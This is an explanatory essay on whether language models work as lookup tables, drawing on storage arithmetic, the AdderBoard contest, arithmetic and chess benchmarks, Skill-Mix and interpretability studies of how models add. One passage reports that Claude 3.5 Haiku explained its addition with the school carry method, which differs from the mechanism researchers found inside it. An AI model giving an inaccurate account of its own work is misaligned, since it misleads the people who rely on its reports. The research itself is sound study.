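There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so there are 10²⁰ pairs of them. A sum can take about 20 billion values, so storing one takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁰) = 34.2 bits. A complete table of sums therefore needs about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, or 430 billion gigabytes.

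At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can store 3.6 trillion bits, enough for 105 billion sums, or about one pair in a billion. At the 16-bit ceiling, it can store sums for about one pair in 200 million. Guessing adds almost nothing, because even the most common sum, 9,999,999,999, is right for only one pair in ten billion.

The gap depends heavily on the length of the numbers being added. The table below shows how much of a complete addition table a trillion-parameter model could store.

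| Maximum digits in each number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Share of the table at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 17.6 | all | all |
| 6 | 10¹² | 20.9 | 17% | 76% |
| 7 | 10¹⁴ | 24.3 | 0.15% | 0.66% |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 27.6 | 0.0013% | 0.0058% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 34.2 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000005% |

A table of all sums of numbers with up to five digits would fill only about 5% of the model's measured capacity, so storage limits don't rule out a lookup table there. The storage argument begins to apply between six and seven digits and is very strong from eight. Treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one entry would halve the table, but this would move the boundary by less than one digit.

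### Testing on 10,000 pairs

Nobody can try all 10²⁰ pairs, so testers draw a random sample. A model that gets a share p of all pairs wrong has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of answering 10,000 random pairs without an error. For p = 0.03%, that chance is about 5%, so a perfect score on 10,000 pairs shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%.

An error rate of 0.03% would still mean 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers, so a perfect score on the sample doesn't prove that a model can add every pair. But the test gives far stronger evidence against a table than is needed. A table that holds one sum in a billion has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing at least one of the 10,000 sampled pairs, so even one correct answer would be very hard to explain by lookup. A model with 1% accuracy would get about a hundred right.

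### AdderBoard

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. The contest grew out of an experiment in which he gave the same request to two AI coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code produced a transformer with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644.

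Other people soon made much smaller models. By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and a listed accuracy of 100%. At 32 bits each, 62 parameters contain 1,984 bits, enough for 58 of the 10²⁰ sums. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, they would hold six. *MicroAdder*, by Arseniy Zarechnev, who publishes as evindor, describes a later model with 57 parameters. That model correctly answered all 10,000 random pairs and the ten special cases that the contest's checking program adds.

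The rules require a transformer with at least one attention layer that writes its answer one token at a time. The surrounding software must be generic enough to run a transformer trained for another task. For example, a contestant can't track the carry in ordinary program code and leave the model to add only single digits.

The contest's rules for counting parameters also affect how much we can infer from the totals. If two parts of a network share a number, the contest counts it once. This is fair for measuring storage, since using a number twice doesn't make it hold more information. The contest doesn't count fixed position codes, which tell the network where each token is in the text and come from a formula instead of training. This is more generous, because the designer has to choose the constants in the formula, such as the amplitude of 3.5 and slope of 0.15 for the wave in Zarechnev's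 model. The layout of the network also reflects many rounds of trial and error. One grid of ten numbers in his model does three jobs.

The parameter count therefore understates how much information went into these models. To be safe, we could count the whole program that defines the network as storage. A 10,000-character program would contain 80,000 bits, enough to store about 2,300 sums, and the conclusion about lookup tables would be the same.

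AdderBoard has a second category for networks whose parameters people set by hand or by calculation. These entries show that a transformer of a given size can represent addition, whether or not training would find the right settings. The smallest on the April leaderboard has ten parameters. Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* in October that his AI research agent had built a five-parameter transformer that passed all 10,010 cases in the contest's checking program. Five 32-bit parameters have room to store only four sums. He gives the earlier record as six parameters, which is disputed, or ten under a strict reading of the rules.

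These networks only do addition, so they provide little evidence about how a large language model adds. But they do show that the storage a task needs can be unrelated to the number of its inputs, and that ordinary training can find such a solution. The small tables and rules that make this possible are a separate question from how storage compares with the number of inputs.

### What random pairs miss

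In column addition, a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. A carry can therefore travel through a long run of such columns, as it does in 9,999,999,999 + 1. Sums with long runs are the hardest for a small transformer, and random sampling almost never produces them. Each column has a one in ten chance of adding up to 9, so the chance that six given columns all do is one in a million.

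A model that failed on every pair with six or more such columns in a row would still have about a 95% chance of getting all 10,000 random ten-digit pairs right. This is why the ten special cases in AdderBoard's checking program include the longest carries. evindor dealt with the same problem in training by starting with 80% carry-heavy examples and gradually reducing their share to zero.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) shows how a model can get a perfect score and still have such a weakness. In ten separate sessions, an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the parameters of small language models from the Qwen2.5 family. It could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. All ten versions then got every problem right on a hidden test with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 30 digits. But according to the agent's own reports, each version can fail when a problem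 has enough columns in a row whose two digits add up to 9. The number needed is between five and eight, depending on the version. About a quarter of 3,000-problem tests like this one would contain a run of five such columns, and about one in 4,000 would contain a run of eight.

This weakness doesn't undermine the argument against a lookup table. The storage argument concerns accuracy on random pairs, and a model that fails on one pair in a million is still right almost a billion times more often than a table would be. The weakness does matter for the further claim that the model has learned addition, because a system that can handle only a limited number of carries has learned something slightly different.

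### How well language models add long numbers

Language models that can run code usually use it for long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models without code, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. The models added two numbers with the same number of digits, with 100 random pairs for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

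The models made errors that a table would not make. Two mistakes in column addition can explain 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. One is misalignment, or shifting one number a few places to the side before adding. The other is a near-miss carry, which means carrying from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from one that adds up to 10. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, many wrong answers differed from the right one in only a few digits. A table with no entry for a question would have no way to get most of the digits right.

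GPT-5 added numbers more accurately when their length in digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers from the left into three-digit tokens, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. This suggests that how a model reads numbers affects how it adds them, whatever method it uses.

Newer models do much better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, compared ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. A model could write up to 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on the 40 sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, of which they got 37, 36 and 27 right. Five models with public parameters got between 149 and 199 of the 220 right, and they mostly failed by running out of tokens.

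There are about 10⁶⁰⁰ pairs of 300-digit numbers, and Shieber's physical limit on the storage capacity of the universe is about 10¹²⁰ bits. A table could therefore hold only a vanishingly small share of these sums, so the models' success on random ones rules out lookup. Twenty problems per length are enough to show this, but too few to measure reliability well, because a model that gets all 20 right could still have an error rate of up to about 14%.

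Mohsenvand points out that GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones. His own system avoids this problem by working through each sum in small steps. These steps can present only 2,446 different views to the model, and he checked all of them.

The decline with length doesn't point to retrieval either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, with about 200,000 prompts. They suggest that a model applies roughly the right procedure but gives a little attention to irrelevant tokens at each step, and that these small errors build up until one of them changes a digit. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. For q = 2, it simplifies to

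accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²)),

where c is the length of the problem. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A lookup table in a trillion-parameter model would instead drop from perfect to nearly zero between five and eight digits.

The formula fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt told Pro to go through the digits by a fixed procedure, its accuracy followed the formula. Raju and Netrapalli think that Pro may use different methods for different lengths. The fit is good evidence about the shape of the decline in accuracy, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Bie and colleagues found that errors on near-miss carries are largely independent and equally likely, whereas Raju and Netrapalli say that independent errors per digit don't fit their data. Both findings can be right, because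 the first is about one type of error and the second is about whole answers.

### Chess

Chess has far more possible positions than any computer could list, and researchers at Google DeepMind have used it to make a similar argument. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chess alone, so the results show what the architecture can do but not what a chatbot does.

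The researchers collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish, a leading chess program, then estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 equal ranges and trained the transformer to predict the range from the position and the move. To play, their software runs the model on every legal move and chooses the one with the best predicted chance. Unlike Stockfish, the transformer makes its estimates without searching through possible continuations.

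The largest model, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached an Elo rating of 2895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. A player's Elo rating rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is stronger.

The researchers write that almost every new game contains positions that were not in the training data, and that this "rules out memorization as a possible explanation". They found that 14.7% of the positions in a test set of new games had also occurred in training, mostly early in the game. Only 133 of the 10,000 puzzles (1.33%) had occurred in training. Even if the model solved all 133, it also solved 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95.3%.

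This rules out a table that finds the exact position and returns the stored answer. The overlap may be somewhat higher than reported, since a position with the colors reversed is the same problem but was probably counted as new. However, reversed positions are very unlikely to account for 95% of the puzzles.

The storage limit is weaker evidence against a lookup table than it might seem. Each estimate is one of 128 ranges, which takes seven bits to store, so the 15.3 billion estimates take up to 107 billion bits. This is 110 times what 270 million parameters can store at the measured capacity of 3.6 bits each, and 25 times the ceiling of 16 bits each. But a player needs only the best move in each position. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, storing it takes about five bits per position, or 2.6 billion bits for all 530 million positions. That is 2.7 times the measured capacity, but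 below the ceiling of 4.3 billion bits. The largest model could therefore hold the best moves for a good part of its training positions, and only the fact that the test positions are new shows that such a table would not be enough.

The storage argument is stronger for a smaller model. Its 9 million parameters can store the best moves for about 6.6 million positions, just over 1% of the training set, yet it solved 88.9% of the puzzles. That is only 6.5 percentage points below the larger model, which has 30 times as much storage.

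The results probably don't rule out memorization in a wider sense. Two chess positions that differ by one pawn at the edge of the board often have the same best move, and many puzzles use well-known patterns, such as trapping a king behind its own pawns. A model could store many such patterns and match new positions to them, as in nearest match or template filling. Ten-digit sums leave much less room for this, because changing any digit changes the answer. For a system that knows some chess patterns, g in the inequality is far above blind guessing, so the bound is weak.

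In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's method for valuing positions. They say the result supports seeing large transformers as a general way to approximate algorithms, instead of "mere" recognizers of statistical patterns. The test scores show that the model's estimates often agree with Stockfish's, but they don't show how the model produces those estimates. A good recognizer of patterns could agree just as often.

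The model also had some help from Stockfish in earning this rating. When all of the model's top five moves had a predicted winning chance above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the software played Stockfish's choice among them. Without this help, the model sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest this rating was lower because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and because programs punish the model's occasional blunders more severely.

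General language models had not reached this level by April 2026, when *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) described them as still struggling with chess. The best reasoning model it names is OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition tournament between AI models.

### Combinations of writing skills

Ordinary language has no obvious list of inputs, so researchers who want to count them must first define a set. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses 101 skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (reasoning from "if P then Q" and P to Q), along with 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each input combines k randomly chosen skills with a random topic, and a language model must write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills. The text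 can have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model cannot succeed by stringing together one stock sentence per skill.

GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted. GPT-4 earned full marks on 68% of combinations of three skills, and GPT-3.5 on 20%. On combinations of five skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 36% and GPT-3.5 on 4%.

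To find out whether GPT-4 could have seen the combinations before, Yu and colleagues estimated how often they occur in training text. They used RedPajama, a public collection of text, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trained GPT-4 on. If an average skill occurs in a share pₛ of short passages, an average topic in a share pₜ, and the collection has L sentences, then the expected number of passages with a given topic and k given skills is at most

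pₛᵏ × pₜ × L.

After removing the 17 most common skills, the estimates are at most 0.0144 for pₛ, 0.0022 for pₜ and 50 billion for L. With these values, the formula implies that the training text contains at most 7% of all combinations for five skills and 0.1% for six.

On this harder version, which also deducts points for naming a skill in the text, GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. Even if GPT-4 got every combination that occurs in the training text right, at least 5 of the 12 percentage points for five skills, and nearly all of the 8 for six, must come from combinations it had never seen. The researchers state the result more cautiously, saying that GPT-4 had never seen more than a third of the five-skill combinations it got right and a majority of the six-skill ones.

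The comparison for five skills is uncertain. The scores for the harder version appear to come from the original 100 combinations, after dropping those that include a common skill. By my arithmetic, that would leave about 39 combinations of five skills, so GPT-4's 12% would be about five successes. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 27%, a range that includes the 7% that the training text might cover. The 7% estimate also assumes that skills occur independently of each other, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If skills cluster, as they might in a rhetoric textbook that illustrates several on the same page, the estimate can be too low.

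The result for six skills is much safer, because clustering would have to make the combinations about 80 times more common than the formula predicts to account for GPT-4's successes. The sample is even smaller, with about three successes, but any success rate well above 0.1% is enough for the argument.

Storage has little to do with this conclusion. With 84 skills and 100 topics, there are about 40 billion ways to combine six skills with one topic. A five-sentence answer of about 100 tokens takes 300 bits at the assumed 3 bits per token, so answers to 8% of the combinations take about a trillion bits. A trillion-parameter model could store that, but the answers don't occur in its training text, so nobody would expect it to have stored them.

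Yu and colleagues say GPT-4's results go beyond "stochastic parrot" behavior, which they define as failing to use combinations of skills and topics that did not occur in training. But the parrot described in the 2021 paper stitches word sequences together, so it could well produce combinations that nobody had written before. Skill-Mix gives good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't retrieving whole stored answers, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 understood what it wrote or how large the pieces it combined were.

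### Why the number of possible prompts is the wrong comparison

The inequality treats the chance that a table holds the answer as K/N, the share of possible questions the table covers. If some questions are more common than others, that chance is the total probability of the questions in the table, which can be far higher than K/N.

Suppose there are a trillion possible questions, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, as in Feldman's example. A table of the million most common questions covers one possible question in a million, but it answers 51% of the questions people ask. A tester who used K/N would conclude that a system with 51% accuracy could not be using a table of this size.

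The chess data show the same effect in practice. Just ten different pieces can stand on a chessboard in about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways, though the rules forbid some of them. The 530 million training positions are about a billionth of that number, so a random position would almost never match one of them. Yet 14.7% of the positions in new games had occurred in training, because people keep playing the same openings.

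The number of possible prompts is an even worse guide to how many a language model answers correctly. Nobody has tested a model on a random sample of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. The questions people ask and examiners set come from a much smaller, very uneven set that nobody has counted. A high exam score is therefore evidence about questions like those on the exam. Multiplying that score by the number of possible prompts would treat a few thousand familiar questions as a representative sample of 10⁴⁰⁰ mostly unfamiliar strings.

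AdderBoard and Skill-Mix avoid this problem because a computer draws their questions at random from a list the testers defined, but their results apply only to that list. A random pair from AdderBoard's range almost always has at least one number with nine or ten digits, and the chance that both numbers are below 1,000 is one in 10¹⁴. Its 10,000 random pairs would almost certainly not show whether a model can add 3 and 5.

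Everyday use has the opposite bias. If people mostly ask a chatbot to add short numbers, a model could get nearly all their sums right by looking them up in a table that covers numbers with up to five digits. That table would take up about 5% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, but it would get almost none of AdderBoard's random pairs right.

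## Can a small set of stored templates cover a very large input space?

A table of 20,000 small sums is enough to add two numbers of any length, and it takes only about 153,000 bits. A million templates would fit in less than a thousandth of a trillion-parameter model and could cover more inputs than anyone could list. The storage argument therefore rules out a table with one entry per question, but it is almost no evidence against a model that reuses smaller stored pieces.

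### Adding with a table of small sums

Suppose a system stores the sum of every pair of numbers from 00 to 99, with and without a carry of 1. That makes 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 entries. The sums run from 0 to 199, so each takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and the whole table takes about 153,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, it needs about 42,000 parameters.

To add 3,758 and 4,967, the system looks up 58 + 67 without a carry and finds 125. It writes down 25 and carries the 1. It then looks up 37 + 49 with a carry and finds 87, which gives 8,725. Ten-digit numbers take five lookups and hundred-digit numbers take fifty, but the table stays the same size. This method works like Levesque's Book D, adapted to two numbers instead of a list of twenty.

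The system can also use shorter or longer groups of digits. Longer groups need fewer lookups but a far larger table:

| Digits per lookup | Entries | Bits per entry | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.3 | 240 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 7.6 | 42,000 |
| 3 | 2 million | 11.0 | 6.1 million |
| 5 | 20 billion | 17.6 | 98 billion |
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 34.2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

Each of these tables can add numbers of any length. A trillion-parameter model has room for all of them except the last, so the storage argument rules out only that one. The three-digit table would suit a model like GPT-5, which reads numbers in three-digit tokens, and it would take up about six million of the trillion parameters.

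Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) raised a version of this possibility in *Learning to Execute*. They trained a pre-transformer neural network with about 2.5 million parameters to predict the output of short computer programs, and it reached 99% accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers. In critiquing this result, they point out that a network could memorize all sums of two-digit numbers and use them to add longer numbers two digits at a time. They call this scheme "far from correct", and it ignores carries. On random ten-digit numbers, it would get only about 6.5% of sums entirely right, because each of the four lower pairs produces a carry about half the time.

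A table that ignores carries would still get about four digits in five right. This matters because Zaremba and Sutskever scored each digit separately and showed the network the correct earlier digits before each prediction. The network's 99% is well above what that table could reach, so it must have handled most carries somehow. But a table that includes the carry is only twice as large and gets every digit right, so it also falls under Zaremba and Sutskever's worry that they don't know how heavily the network relied on memorization.

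Language models face a further problem because they write the leading digits of a sum first, before working through the columns on the right. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks the task into three small parts that solve this. One adds the two digits in a column and ignores the carry, another checks whether a carry comes from the column to the right, and the third checks whether a column adds up to exactly 9. As tables over the 100 possible digit pairs, the three parts take 332 + 100 + 100 = 532 bits. With five digits per number, they cover 10 billion questions. In training, the transformer learned the last digit of the answer much faster than the others, because that digit never depends on a carry.

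### A million templates

The same arithmetic applies to word problems. If a template and its recipe take 1,000 bits, enough for about 330 tokens of text at 3 bits per token, a million templates take a billion bits. That is about 280 million parameters, or 0.03% of a trillion-parameter model. A template with five slots that each accept 1,000 values covers 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ inputs. If the templates don't overlap, a million of them cover 10²¹ inputs, ten times the number of pairs of ten-digit numbers.

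These totals are easy to inflate because nearly all of the 10¹⁵ inputs differ only in names and quantities. A template that covers them all still fails on a problem in which two crates arrive empty.

The totals also hold only if the answers follow a rule. If the answers were arbitrary, the template would need a table with 10¹⁵ entries, one for each way of filling its slots. Where there is a rule such as A × B − C, small tables like the one for addition could compute the answers, and all the word problems could share them.

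The system must also choose the right template. Picking one out of a million takes 20 bits, which the system has to get from the wording of the question. Some of each template's 1,000 bits must therefore describe which questions it fits, including questions in unfamiliar words. Matching questions to templates is probably the hardest part of a template account to explain, and counting bits doesn't show how well a model does it.

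### Short descriptions

The storage argument rules out only lookup tables, for a general reason. A model has too few possible settings to produce most of the lists of answers that exceed its capacity. The ones it can produce are those with a short description, and the correct sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers are one such list. Those sums take up 3.4 × 10²¹ bits, but a table of two-digit sums and a paragraph of instructions describe them all in fewer than 200,000 bits.

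The Kolmogorov complexity of a list is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random list has no program much shorter than itself, which is why experiments on capacity use random strings. A network's capacity rules out a list only if the list's shortest description as network parameters is too large to fit. A set of templates and an algorithm are both short descriptions, so capacity rules out neither.

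A "short" procedure can still be very large in a large model. A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each can hold 450 gigabytes, so the argument allows both an elegant procedure of a few hundred bits and a clumsy collection of a hundred million special cases. Most people would call these by different names, but we can't tell which one a model has from the size of the input space.

The argument does set a minimum on how often the model must reuse what it stores. A trillion-parameter model has room for about 105 billion entries the size of a ten-digit sum. To answer nearly all of the 10²⁰ pairs correctly, it must use each entry for almost a billion pairs on average, so whatever it has stored must be very general.

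For very small networks, this minimum can also rule out some tables of parts. At the measured rate, the 62 parameters of the trained AdderBoard model would hold about 220 bits, while the table of single-digit sums with a carry takes 864. If that rate applies to networks this small, the model doesn't store even the digit table entry by entry, and must use the order of the digits on a number line. This isn't a proof, because the table would fit in the 1,984 bits of the 62 parameters at full precision.

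### What researchers have found inside models that add

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have looked for the pieces directly, mainly by changing one part of the calculation while the model works on a problem and observing how the answer changes. For example, they might copy part of the model's internal state from another problem into its calculation of 21 + 17. If the answer moves toward the other problem's answer, that part carries information about the sum.

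Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They asked the models for sums, differences, products and quotients of numbers small enough to be single tokens, such as 226 − 68. The models computed the answer in the later MLP layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it. A neuron is a unit in an MLP layer that responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others, and its response raises or lowers the scores of particular output tokens.

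Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. No single neuron determined the answer, but many neurons each added a little to the score of the right number. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

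To test the explanation, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule dropped by 29% on average, from 95%, and it dropped less on other problems. When they instead chose the neurons that should matter for one particular problem, switching off 25 per layer brought the accuracy of a model called Pythia close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", although they also describe the heuristics as memorized rules. Their evidence clearly contradicts a table of questions and answers, since each neuron contributes to thousands of problems. The evidence against an algorithm is weaker, because they looked for patterns that people recognize, and a procedure spread over many neurons might look like unrelated rules when one examines each neuron by itself. They also note that models that read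 numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more regular structure in three models of similar size. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98%. The models represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position six tenths of the way around. The other main circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. Together, the line and circles form a shape that the researchers call a generalized helix.

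Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations. To compute 36 + 59 on the circle with a period of 10, the model adds 0.6 of a turn to 0.9 of a turn. The total is 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, 0.36 of a turn plus 0.59 of a turn gives 0.95, the position of 95. Neighboring numbers on this circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

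Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses this helix. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with the point on the helix for the right one. This restored about 86% of the effect of copying the entire correct state. They also found that attention layers bring the helix positions of the two numbers together, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the position of the sum, and later layers turn it into a token. They could not isolate the step that combines the two positions into one, which is the most important part of the procedure, but they suspect that the model uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

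The two findings may describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows the circle with a period of 2, and one that responds to a range of results follows a wave with a long period. However, Nikankin and colleagues think these periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the helix could be one method among several.

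Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds two-digit numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the result for 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate only needs to be within about five of the sum, because the last digits determine the final digit.

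The pathway for last digits is a lookup in a small table, and the model uses it for more than sums. The researchers found the part for 6 and 9 active when Haiku predicted the year in a journal citation, where the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ended in 9. When they asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it repeated the school method from its training text, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which differs from the method they found inside it.

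These findings are limited because the method, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, traces the steps in a "replacement model" rather than the original. The replacement model swaps the MLP layers for components that are easier to interpret but only approximate those layers. The researchers then test important steps on the original model by changing its internal state.

In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, only 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move six positions around a circle of twelve, because it represents the months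 on such a circle.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. When the source was "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, and never a month. For questions the model had originally got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still led to the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

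Each of the 28 neurons has about 12,000 parameters, so together they have about 344,000. At 3.6 bits each, these could store a complete table of the sums from 1 + 1 to 100 + 100 sixteen times over, so the size of the mechanism does not rule out a lookup table. The evidence that the neurons hold something other than such a table comes from how they respond and from what happened when the researchers changed them.

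A network may not use a small table even when one would work. Binary addition needs a table of only eight entries, one for each combination of two bits and a carry. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. After fewer than 50 passes through three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, the model was almost perfect on the rest. With random answers in place of the correct ones, it took 1,000 passes to learn 87.8% of the training pairs and learned nothing about the others. Maltoni and Ferrara think the model is more likely to convert the symbols to quantities, add them and convert the sum back than to apply the eight-entry table.

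### How the four claims fare

A model is not a lookup table on any task where it correctly answers a good share of questions drawn uniformly at random from a large enough space. Ten-digit addition is the clearest example. For tasks with few possible inputs, such as adding two-digit numbers, storage limits can't rule out a lookup table, and only studies of the model's internals or behavior can settle the question.

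Retrieving the nearest match does little better on addition if "nearest" means numerically closest. If a trillion-parameter model spread its 105 billion stored sums evenly over all pairs of ten-digit numbers, neighboring entries would be about 31,000 apart in each number. The closest stored answer to a random question would typically be wrong by about 10,000, and would be exactly right about once in 31,000 questions. Correcting that answer for the difference between the stored question and the one asked would itself require addition.

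The result changes if the system can learn which problems count as similar. There are about 20 billion possible sums of two ten-digit numbers, and a model could store one example of each in about 19% of a trillion parameters. If it treated problems with the same sum as most similar, retrieving the nearest match would answer all 10²⁰ questions correctly. But finding the right example requires the sum of the new numbers, so the similarity measure would have to do the addition.

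This bears on a theoretical result that critics could cite in favor of the nearest-match account. In Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, the claim covers every network trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture. A kernel machine is a program that stores training examples and compares each new input x with them. Its output has the form

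f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … ,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the stored examples, the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on set how much each example counts. In Domingos's result, K measures how similarly the model treats two inputs along the path that its parameters took during training. He concludes that a network's parameters can be seen as the training examples laid on top of one another.

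If that is right, every trained network is a kind of similarity matcher. But the result applies equally to a small transformer that has learned to add and to one that has memorized random labels, so it can't distinguish them. The similarity also depends on the network itself. In a network that adds, two problems with no digits in common could count as similar because the same parts handle them. Domingos's result therefore describes in general how training examples shape a model. The claim that models copy the answer to the most similar question is much narrower, though it remains plausible for tasks such as sorting film reviews.

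The storage argument gives no evidence against the template claim, and whether the claim is true depends on the task. For addition, the studies found parts of the models that respond to properties of the numbers, such as their last digits or approximate size, and Llama's adder works the same way for sums and for calculations with months. These mechanisms don't resemble a sentence with open slots. In word problems, a model could fill a template and then pass the numbers to a shared adder, but the arithmetic studies don't test whether it does.

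The studies best fit the fourth claim, that models combine many small pieces. The near-miss carries that Bie and colleagues observed also fit it. Suppose a model applied the same slightly unreliable step at each column of a sum. If such an error could occur in n columns, and the model independently got each one wrong with probability p, it would get the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and ten such columns, that is 82%.

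Language models also combine pieces outside arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers found that to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku activates its representation of Texas and combines it with a tendency to name a capital, which gives Austin. It has also learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so it uses a two-step inference and a stored association at the same time. In a medical case, Haiku suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed its representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication not mentioned in the question, its leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the other diagnosis it had represented.

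### Whether reuse counts as retrieval

Critics of language models can accept nearly all of this. Bender, Kambhampati and Chollet never proposed a table with an entry for each question, so refuting that idea doesn't refute their views. They can add that if a model depends, as they claim, on pieces tied to particular wording, it should fail when the wording changes but the logic doesn't, as GPT-4 did when Kambhampati's group disguised the planning puzzles.

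They also argue, much as Block does, that people did the thinking. If a model answers the bottle problem with a recipe it absorbed from thousands of worked examples, the people who wrote those examples found the recipe. On this view, a template that covers 10¹⁵ problems needed one human insight, and that number measures how useful the insight was, not how well the model reasons.

Defenders answer that choosing the right template, filling it correctly and combining it with others is computation. Field-programmable gate arrays are computer chips built almost entirely from small lookup tables. They can perform any calculation that fits on them, and people don't usually say that they only retrieve. If "retrieval" covers these chips and children who do sums on paper, then saying that language models only retrieve doesn't distinguish them from any other system that can add.

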